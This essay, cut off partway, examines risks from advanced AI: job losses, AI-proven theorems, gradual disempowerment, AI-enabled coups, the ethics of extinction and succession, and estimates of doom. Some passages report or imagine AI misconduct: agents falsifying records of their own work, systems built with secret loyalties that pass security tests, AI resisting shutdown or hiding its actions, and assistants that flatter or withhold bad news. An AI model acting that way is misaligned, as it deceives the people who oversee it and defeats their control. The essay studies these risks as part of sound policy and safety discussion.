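Some tasks may resist automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that some things people do without effort, such as walking and handling objects, are much harder for machines than logic. If automating essential physical work takes enough computing, people could go on doing it for a very long time and keep a real share of income. This is plausible for work such as plumbing, but it only delays Restrepo's result unless computing stops growing or the work is impossible to automate.

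*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is checking, because machines can produce work far faster than people can verify it. An economy full of unverified work may be producing things that only look valuable. People would then be needed to decide what they want, check that they got it and take responsibility when it goes wrong. Some AI agents in 2026 tried to falsify the records of what they had done, which supports this argument. But machines can already do some of the checking too.

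The last hope is that people could still have an income even if no one needed them. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out its returns. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek argues that a small slice of AGI's output would be enough to compensate workers. Simple arithmetic supports this. An economy growing by 18 per cent a year is ten times as large after about 14 years. If wages were two-thirds of the original output, a tax of about 7 per cent on the larger output would raise as much as people used to earn in wages.

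Ownership would give people an income, but it would not make them needed. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of cash payments, and to spend the gains from AI on jobs in care, teaching and public services, where there is plenty of unmet need today. Whether the people who own the machines would agree to share is a political question, and people who are no longer needed may have little bargaining power.

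### The American job market in 2026

None of this has happened yet, but there are signs that AI is affecting hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, November 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that work on employment. The researchers estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5 per cent fewer, than it would have if growth had kept to its pre-pandemic trend. Most of the missing workers were never hired in the first place. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

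Young people seem to be the most affected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compares occupations using payroll records up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to others, while employment of experienced workers held steady. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), by Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Workers there are not losing their jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones.

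Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same effect in June, July and August 2026 and did not find it. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

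These results can all be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop lowers employment in the exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. That is hard on the graduate, but the economy still has a use for people. While white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 from April 2023, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This pattern would fit the early years of several of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, including the one in which wages recover, so we cannot tell from it which one is coming. Evidence of obsolescence would be a large and lasting fall in labour's share of income while output grew quickly.

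### Mathematics after the AI proofs

In mathematics, the change has come much faster. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and on October 6 it released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis after working with Claude for about six weeks. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

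The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Lean confirmed that every step was valid before any human understood why the theorem was true. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere then started writing a version that people can read.

Shortly before this, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics how they felt about AI, and received 268 answers from nearly 60 institutions. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than they had a couple of months earlier, while 9 per cent thought they were more likely to. It also reports that 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research.

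The percentages may not hold for mathematicians in general, because most respondents were in the United States and people upset about AI had more reason to take part in a voluntary survey. The question was also about expectations, not decisions. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that some 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 per cent had decided to.

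One respondent explained the fear by noting that a university can either hire a postdoctoral researcher for $40,000 a year or give a professor $2,000 worth of AI. As in the example of the letters, the price of AI puts a ceiling on pay, this time for people with doctorates. The comparison assumes that the university wants only the proofs, but Klainerman argues that proofs were never the main purpose of mathematics.

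Klainerman's best example is from the nineteenth century. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained which equations have such a solution by studying the symmetries of their roots. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is unlike Galois's work, because it settles the question with an extremely complicated construction that teaches little about real fluids. He wants the kind of understanding Galois provided in his own field. The proof that certain black holes are stable, to which he contributed, runs to well over two thousand pages, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter one that shows why it works.

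If machines did all the proving, he expects mathematicians to choose the questions and invent the concepts that make the answers illuminating. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, likewise expect the profession to change direction rather than disappear, with less emphasis on who proved a theorem first and more on judgment and explanation.

Klainerman is right that a correct proof can leave people with nearly everything still to understand, as the 17 million lines of Lean code show. His prediction about the division of labour is less certain. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to surpass people within a few years at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as at proving theorems. Klainerman calls this irresponsible, and he is right that answering questions somebody else has posed is different from creating a new field. But the autumn's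 results were mostly answers to existing questions, so they hardly tested whether machines can invent concepts.

Many young mathematicians also dislike the job that would remain. More than half of the respondents would leave if research came to mean only digesting and explaining AI's proofs. As reasons for choosing mathematics, they ranked understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty above solving problems. But they wanted to reach that understanding by their own work, so the ranking does not favour Klainerman's future. One of them compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain tops, which is safe to cross, though someone who has never climbed through the valley will not know why it has to stand there.

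Whether mathematicians can become obsolete depends on what mathematics is for. If the aim is to establish truths, society should fund whatever does that best, which may soon be a machine. The mathematician Tarik Aougab (2026) rejects this view in *Navigating the AI crisis* and holds that mathematics is by definition something humans do. A good reason to agree is that nobody can understand a theorem for someone else. On this view, better machines would not make mathematicians obsolete, just as they have not made chess players obsolete. But far more people are paid by universities to do mathematics than are paid to play chess, and defining mathematics as a human activity will not ensure that universities keep paying them.

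## How people could lose control without a revolt by machines

People whose work nobody needs can still vote, own property and go to court. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that these powers would weaken too, because they rest partly on society's need for human beings. Humanity could then lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. The argument has four premises.

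1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's labour, consent and attention.
2. AI can remove that dependence.
3. Competition punishes companies and governments that keep people in charge.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture make one another worse.

If all four hold, people could lose so much influence that they can no longer win it back. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system does what its designers intend. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a conference version of the same paper, warns that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

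Government provides the clearest example of the first premise. A ruler who wants a large army has to keep soldiers fed and willing to fight, and a state that relies on income tax does better if its taxpayers are healthy and educated. People also look after one another out of kindness and duty, which is why the premise includes the word "partly". But material need has strongly reinforced these motives, and AI could remove that need.

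People could also lose control of culture, though this is less obvious. A belief that led all its followers to starve would die out with them, so lasting ideas have had to leave people alive and fairly productive. AI systems that write and recommend ideas could spread them without that limit. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but he expects people to keep culture in check because they would still be the paying customers. Their spending would be a weaker check if the culture also shaped what they wanted.

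Suppose two firms compete for the same contracts. One lets its AI system answer within a minute, and the other has a manager check each bid the next morning. The manager catches an occasional mistake, but by then most customers have signed with the first firm. The second firm has to drop the check or shrink, although nobody at either firm wanted people to matter less. A law could require both firms to make the check, so the premise also depends on governments being unable or unwilling to pass one. Rival countries have no common lawmaker that could impose such a rule on them.

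### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a society that runs on AI with a state that lives on oil. Such a state needs wells, pipelines and enough soldiers to guard them, but it can neglect its schools without losing much revenue, and it has less reason to bargain with taxpayers. The "curse" is that AGI would give companies and governments everywhere the same incentive to neglect ordinary people.

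Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up. In their example, a firm in 2030 can pay $10,000 a year for an AI system that works 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better than any junior employee. The firm stops hiring juniors, later dismisses those who remain, and then replaces their managers. In a few firms, the board then replaces the chief executive, a step Drago and Laine call their most speculative. The shortfall in American white-collar hiring resembles the first stage, though AI may not be its only cause.

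The comparison with oil states holds only up to a point. Equatorial Guinea fits it well. Oil made the country one of the richest in Africa per head, but many of its people stayed poor, and the same president has ruled since 1979. Norway doesn't fit, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it saves much of the income in a public fund. Qatar is in between. Its citizens pay no income tax and receive free schooling and health care but have little say in who governs them, so people can evidently live comfortably on easy revenue and still lack power.

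Some of the harm that oil does would not carry over to AI. Oil prices swing wildly, and oil exports can push up a country's currency until its other industries cannot sell abroad. But AI could be worse in another respect, because it could let a state do without its people. No oil state has ever been able to do so altogether. Norway's hospitals, shipyards and schools still run on human labour, so a general strike would paralyse the country whatever the oil fund was worth. Even a dictator with oil needs soldiers who obey. Norway's success therefore shows that good institutions can withstand oil wealth, but not that they would survive once people had lost the power to strike.

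### From automated firms to dear bread

Critics have complained that the paper lacks a concrete story. One could be set in an imaginary country of 20 million people.

- Firms replace their staff with AI, and those that hesitate lose customers. Income tax dries up, so the government taxes AI companies instead. It raises $500 billion a year and pays every inhabitant $10,000, which comes to $200 billion. Most people are content.
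- A handful of AI companies now provide 95 per cent of the revenue. A general strike would barely affect the budget, but the departure of one large company would leave a hole in it.
- The companies ask for land and electricity. A hectare that grows $2,000 worth of wheat a year could earn far more under a data centre. Parliament relaxes the law that protects farmland, on the advice of AI systems whose task is to raise revenue. The advice is sound, and revenue rises.
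- Food and electricity become dearer, until $10,000 buys half of what it used to. Voters demand a bigger payment. The companies reply that higher taxes would drive them abroad, and the increase falls short.
- In the next electricity shortage, parliament repeals the rule that gives households priority over data centres. Every step has been lawful, and no AI system has disobeyed anyone.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. It classifies the process as unintentional, involving many agents and no single decisive event.

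This sequence could stop at any step. Local opposition still blocks data centres in the United States, and a government could tie the yearly payment to the price of food. Even if every step happened, feeding everyone would take only $20 billion, or 4 per cent of revenue, if basic food cost $1,000 a person, so a government with even slight concern for its people would probably keep them alive.

Extinction would require one of three further developments. The ministers and shareholders, who also need food, could lose control themselves or stop caring what happened to everyone else. Rivalry between countries could become so fierce that none could spare even 4 per cent. Or industry could grow, with nobody able to stop it, until its heat and pollution left nowhere fit to live. Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction plausible because human flourishing takes substantial resources and the loss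 of control would be worldwide and permanent. Extinction is therefore possible, but the path to it is much less clear than the path to poverty and powerlessness.

### Would loyal AI protect people?

Davidson's main objection is that well-aligned AI would warn people in time. In the made-up country, a truthful adviser would have told every household that the new land law would make its food more expensive. The leaders of the main AI companies and governments, perhaps a few dozen people, would have even better advisers and strong reasons to listen. Davidson also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do.

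Kulveit replies in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that the most capable systems will probably come from a powerful company or government, and will not be "a faithful representative of you, personally, run in your garage". In the example, the systems that advised parliament were aligned with the treasury rather than with parliament. Kulveit adds that by the time superintelligent advisers exist, weaker AI will already have changed the institutions that build them.

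AI that does what people ask could also harm them. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI does not make unwise people wise by satisfying their wishes. For example, someone may want a secure old age but not want to hear bad news. An AI that withholds the bad news is following instructions, even if the person ends up destitute. If it overrides that wish, it may do the person good, but it is then steering them.

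*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a related problem called "situational disempowerment", which includes cases in which a user comes away with a distorted picture of reality or acts against their own values. According to the study, people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI working alone. Such teams could win even if their work reflected human values less well, as long as it was cheaper or better in other ways. More and more of the economy and culture would then drift away from what people value.

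Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined a world in which customers of about 20 leading AI companies prefer flattery to unwelcome facts. The companies stop offering AI that is truthful about the future because it makes them look bad, and eventually they deceive even themselves. He found this story coherent but unlikely, because owners and employees would have strong reasons to want the truth. AI also has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might extend to other subjects. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

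The objection applies well to people who control AI and can act on its advice, but less well to a household that learns its food will become more expensive and has no bargaining power. Even powerful people may not act on a warning if each fears that the others will ignore it. It is unclear whether rivals with brilliant advisers would reach agreement more easily or just find cleverer ways to gain an advantage.

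### Owners and voters

Legal control is a separate safeguard. Davidson argues that if machines do all the work, all income goes to the people who own capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the systems' running costs, and governments could tax the wages at more than half. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper proposing a kind of company through which AI agents could hold assets, notes that people would also keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. It concludes that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political.

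But legal control can remain after real control is gone. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. One of Kulveit's co-authors said in the discussion that he had very little sense of what his own shares were doing, and that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what goes on in their companies. A reader replied, correctly, that shareholders who don't understand how a company works still receive its profits and can spend them as they like.

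The monarchy is also a poor example of losing power without noticing. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II fled the country in 1688. Later kings gave up their remaining powers more quietly, but they knew what had happened to Charles and James.

A better reason for doubt is that property depends on courts and police. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but in a fully automated economy they would have nothing to fall back on. Ownership might protect the owners, but many people own very little, and their votes will protect them only as long as those in power have to respect the result.

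### Could people turn back?

Each step in the made-up country could have been reversed. Parliament, for example, could have restored the land law a year later. Davidson thinks this makes gradual disempowerment less urgent than a takeover. People could watch the problem develop, understand it better than anyone does today, and use powerful AI to help solve it.

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so widespread automation alone is not enough. They add that formal authority could survive after effective influence had gone. A parliament might still have the legal right to restore a law, for example, but that would not be enough unless people could actually get the law restored.

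Kulveit thinks many people avoid this difficulty with a "shell game". When he says workers will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says the state will have less reason to listen to people, they trust in culture and democratic values, and when he doubts those, they go back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three safeguards depend on people being useful, so they could weaken together. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline so subtly that people cede authority before anyone notices, and that even in military systems "human control" still needs a formal definition.

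Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in such scenarios are far too passive, and that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but neglect feedback that would limit it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Workers displaced by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's social protections might absorb the shock better than American institutions. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

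This is a strong argument against a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness, but it is less reassuring about the eventual outcome, because the machine-breakers lost. Hollywood writers could bargain over AI because the studios still needed their scripts. Resistance is most likely to succeed while people can still withhold something that others need. That is a reason to act before automation is complete, rather than wait as Davidson advises.

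*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model. It treats AI systems as lineages that sometimes fail and need restoring. If people prefer to restore the systems that treat them well, aligned systems spread. For this to continue, AI must depend on people, and people must keep directing their help towards aligned systems. The protection weakens as AI learns to restore itself, or as AI systems become too numerous for people to give each one much help. AI that depends entirely on people cannot outlast them, but in the model a sufficiently autonomous AI population keeps growing while the human population declines. The model is not based on data, so it cannot predict when this might happen, but it gives a reason to monitor who can repair and replace AI systems.

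### When people use AI to seize power

Several critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* think its reasoning leads instead to an outcome where most people lose their influence and a few keep it. Davidson finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of the AI companies would lose power unless their AI was misaligned. *Gradual Disempowerment* is more convincing about ordinary citizens, and Davidson is more convincing about the people at the top. For most of humanity, it might not matter much whether those few people keep their power.

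A small group could also take power deliberately. Today even dictators need soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later obey the company. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses everyone else at strategy, weapons design and hacking. Forethought considers company leaders, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and thinks a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

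Better alignment does not prevent this and could make it easier, since an aligned AGI may serve the goals of only a handful of people, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns. For example, a general whose robots always obeyed would not have to worry about a mutiny.

The three ways of losing control call for attention to different things.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden AI takeover | Coup by people using AI |
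|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains control | AI-run institutions, or a small elite | misaligned AI systems | the plotters |
| Speed | years or decades | possibly days or months | quick, after secret preparation |
| Warning signs | states that live on AI revenue; officials who cannot overrule AI advice | AI systems that resist shutdown or hide their actions | secret loyalties; AI that only a few insiders can use |
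| Remedies | wide ownership; stronger democracy; AI that answers to its users | alignment, monitoring and reliable shutdown | audits, shared access and several independent suppliers |

The remedies can conflict. People who fear a sudden AI takeover have a reason to keep the most powerful AI in a few well-guarded laboratories, but those laboratories are also where a coup would be easiest to prepare. Drago and Laine want to reduce this conflict by strengthening the world's defences against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less reason to centralise AI, and by developing AI that makes individual workers more productive instead of replacing them.

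One danger can also lead to another. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely, and his co-author thinks it also makes an AI takeover more likely. A reader in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* added that a human coup could itself end in an AI takeover, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it.

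## How bad would extinction or replacement be?

The last of the five claims is that a risk this large deserves attention before anyone can prove the harm will come. The size of the risk depends partly on what humanity stands to lose. Hardly anyone denies that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but philosophers disagree about whether the people who would otherwise have been born later also count, and whether machines could take their place.

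### What would be lost

Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, about a hundred times as many as the Second World War did. Each would lose the years they had left. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this to be about 40 years on average, which adds up to more than 320 billion years of life.

People would also lose much of what they live for. A doctor may spend her career on a cancer drug that will not be ready until after she retires. If she dies early, a colleague can finish the work, but if everyone dies, no one will be left to finish it or benefit from it. Languages, religions and musical traditions outlast the people who practise them as long as younger people learn them, and extinction would end them all at once.

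In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China about extinction within the next hundred years. In each of three small samples, 66 to 70 per cent called it bad, 6 to 9 per cent called it good, and the rest called it neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died.

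Deaths alone can't explain why extinction is special. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference is that other people will outlive them.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. They are right if only deaths count. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill only 80 million more.

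Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole period were a single day, civilisation so far would fit into less than a second.

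He expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and nearly all possible happiness is still to come. Others care less about total happiness than about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas are probably also in the future.

Longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do, builds on this reasoning. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives, which is the total if a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, each for a century. That is more than a million times the number of people alive today, so if every future life counted equally, the deaths of everyone now living would be less than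 a millionth of the loss from extinction. Mogensen lists Parfit, Bostrom and Ord among those who explain the importance of preventing extinction this way.

The estimate assumes that humanity would otherwise last a billion years. If another disaster would end it in a thousand years anyway, the loss would be about 80 billion lives at today's population, ten times the number of people alive now. The argument also assumes that future lives would be good on the whole. If most of them would be miserable, it would be better if they were never lived.

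Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's comparison on the public, using a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent instead of 99. They gave each group a different version of the question. The table covers only people who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, and shows how many of them saw the greater difference between 80 per cent and 100.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
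|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about how most people would answer. The results suggest that people think first of the victims and tend to forget the long term until somebody mentions it. They do not show that Parfit's own answer is correct. The last version of the question describes a future better than today "in every conceivable way", and losing such a future would be expected to affect people's answers.

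### Does anyone lose by not being born?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Someone who is never conceived cannot be made worse off, so the absence of future generations wrongs no one, and extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist. That harm would still be enormous. Killing all eight billion people alive would cause as many deaths as now occur in roughly 130 years, at about 170,000 a day.

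But this view can also make a dangerous gamble look attractive, as Bostrom shows. Suppose a superintelligence would either kill everyone immediately or cure ageing. If everybody's yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for another 1,400 years on average, instead of 40. Let x be the probability that the machine kills everyone. Building it then raises life expectancy if

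(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. Much depends on the cure. If success added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a patient can refuse surgery, whereas the developers of a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, only as a possible part of a more complicated view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent.

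Counting years of life also leaves out what living people want for the world after them. A grandmother might turn down a good chance of living another thousand years if failure would mean the end of her family and everything she had worked for. Her wish can matter on a person-affecting view because she exists.

Neither side of this dispute has a satisfactory theory. Suppose a government adopts a risky nuclear policy, and an accident kills thousands of people centuries later. The policy also changed who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for any of them. Parfit concluded that the objection to such a policy cannot be that it harms anyone. Defenders of person-affecting views can answer that the accident has victims, while extinction leaves no later generation to suffer.

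If every possible happy life counts, then a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of people who live extremely well. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that would avoid all such problems, and admitted he had failed to find one.

Extinction would be the worst event in human history even if that theory is wrong. The dispute matters when comparing extinction with disasters that leave survivors, and when deciding how large a risk is worth taking to benefit people alive now.

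### The case for welcoming successors

Parfit's reasons for wanting humanity to survive include nothing that only human beings could have. If machines could be happier than people, better at science and fairer to one another, a longtermist might have reason to want them to take over. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed this prospect in *Mind Children* (1988). He described future machines as the children of our minds, who would support us for a while and then go their own way as we faded out like elderly parents.

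Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), is the best-known defender of succession today. He is also trying to build more capable machines. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he set up his own company in July 2026. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think succession is inevitable.

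1. No government or organisation decides for humanity as a whole how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI or AI-enhanced people will inherit the world. The fourth step is less certain than he suggests, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. A much larger gap in intelligence might matter more, as it does between humans and chimpanzees. But even if his argument is sound, it doesn't show that this outcome would be good.

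Sutton is also glad because people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building one would be a triumph. He sees the creation of designed minds as the universe's fourth great stage, after stars, planets and life. Such minds could understand and redesign themselves, whereas living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. He thinks it is up to us whether to regard them as our offspring, and in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also thinks humanity's record is poor and warns against the feeling that whoever came first should always be in charge. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

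The strongest case for accepting replacement by machines relies on how people already treat their children. Every generation hands the world to another whose values seem strange, and few parents think they are entitled to stop this. If machines were conscious, kind and wise, excluding them for not being human would look like prejudice. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) calls the appeal of this view "the lure of surrender" and rejects it as an abdication of responsibility.

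### Objections to succession

How bad replacement would be depends heavily on whether Searle was right that robots cannot be conscious. Successors that felt nothing might fill the galaxy with telescopes and symphonies, but to a utilitarian this would be as great a loss as an empty galaxy, because nobody would enjoy them. No reliable test for machine consciousness exists, and if unconscious machines replaced people, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

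Conscious successors might also value nothing that people recognise. A machine that loved calculating the digits of pi and did nothing else would add no art or justice to the universe, however happy it was. Patel told Sutton that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. He suggested treating AI like a child, whose parents shouldn't plan her career but can teach her to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there were values everyone could agree on, but thought it very important that change be voluntary.

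That condition is difficult to meet. Nobody has agreed to hand over the world, and if Sutton's first step is right, no organisation could agree on everyone's behalf. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats succession as an ideology that might persuade humanity to give up setting its own goals, but the people it persuaded still could not consent for the rest.

The hardest case to judge is peaceful, voluntary extinction. Suppose people grew so fond of AI companions that they adopted them as heirs instead of having children, until the last human died of old age. A person-affecting view gives little reason to object, since everyone got what they chose. A utilitarian might even call it progress if the machines were happy. Some philosophers would hold that humanity's existence is valuable in itself, but they then have to say whether humanity would be worth preserving if future people were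 going to be miserable.

*Why I am not a successionist* objects that such heirs would not be our descendants. In its analogy, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. This is quite unlike apes gradually evolving into humans. *Alignment and succession* adds that people may protect themselves and their lineage without having to justify it in "objective" terms. This seems right. A father who rescues his daughter from a fire before a cleverer child has not made a moral mistake. The argument gives people good grounds to refuse successors, but it does not show that those who freely choose them are wrong.

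Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that people who reject separate machine successors may still not want our species to survive. Many technologists hope instead to merge with machines or upload their minds, and they expect these transformed people to replace biological humanity. Volunteers would at least have consented to the change, but it is less clear what would happen to people who declined.

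### Life without necessary work

Human obsolescence could also leave people alive and comfortable but with nothing they have to do. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people and that they would be better off without it if they had another income. He is more worried about machines taking over everything else, including making discoveries and solving moral and political problems, because people's efforts would then hardly affect the world.

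Danaher considers two responses to human obsolescence. In a "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to keep up with the machines. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and other activities whose rules and goals they choose. No machine can climb a mountain for a climber, because if she reached the summit by helicopter, she would not have climbed it.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that technology has solved nearly every problem. He calls this "post-instrumental", because nobody's efforts are needed for any practical purpose. It would affect much more than jobs. A man who runs to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and a machine might be better than a mother at bringing up her daughter. In a review of the book, Chace doubts that problems would ever run out, because solving one has always revealed several more.

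Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes some of the answers Bostrom considers, including honouring traditions, making the universe more interesting and the "gift of purpose". A friend gives you a purpose by wanting something from you personally. For example, she may want you to sing at her wedding, even if a machine has a better voice.

People who think that we need to be needed will find this unsatisfying. A firefighter's pride depends on there being a real fire, and a friend who invents a task to cheer you up doesn't need your help. Many of the young mathematicians surveyed in 2026 felt much the same about a career spent explaining AI's proofs. For people like them, no income could make up for losing necessary work. But plenty of necessary work is dull or painful, and the people who do it might not miss it. Someone can also be needed without being the most competent, as when a child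 wants her own father at her bedside even if a machine tells better stories.

Both philosophers describe what could happen if things go well. Whether obsolete people could keep such a life would depend on who controlled the machines. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was much better than everyone dying.

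On a person-affecting view he is clearly right, and if the ruler were kind enough, people might live better than they do now. A longtermist might be less reassured. If humanity stayed comfortable for a billion years but could never again choose its own direction, much of what Parfit hoped for might be lost even though nobody had died. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want from AGI. People who had lost control of their future could not make that decision.

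## How likely is it, and what are the estimates worth?

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from less than one in a million to 99.99 per cent. The low figures come from some participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament, and the high one from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)", and Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent but told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". Some guesses are better explained than others, and the explanations are often more informative than the numbers.

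### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the danger of an AI takeover into six claims about the years up to 2070. He gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans ahead, understands its situation and is very capable in areas such as science, hacking or persuasion (65 per cent).
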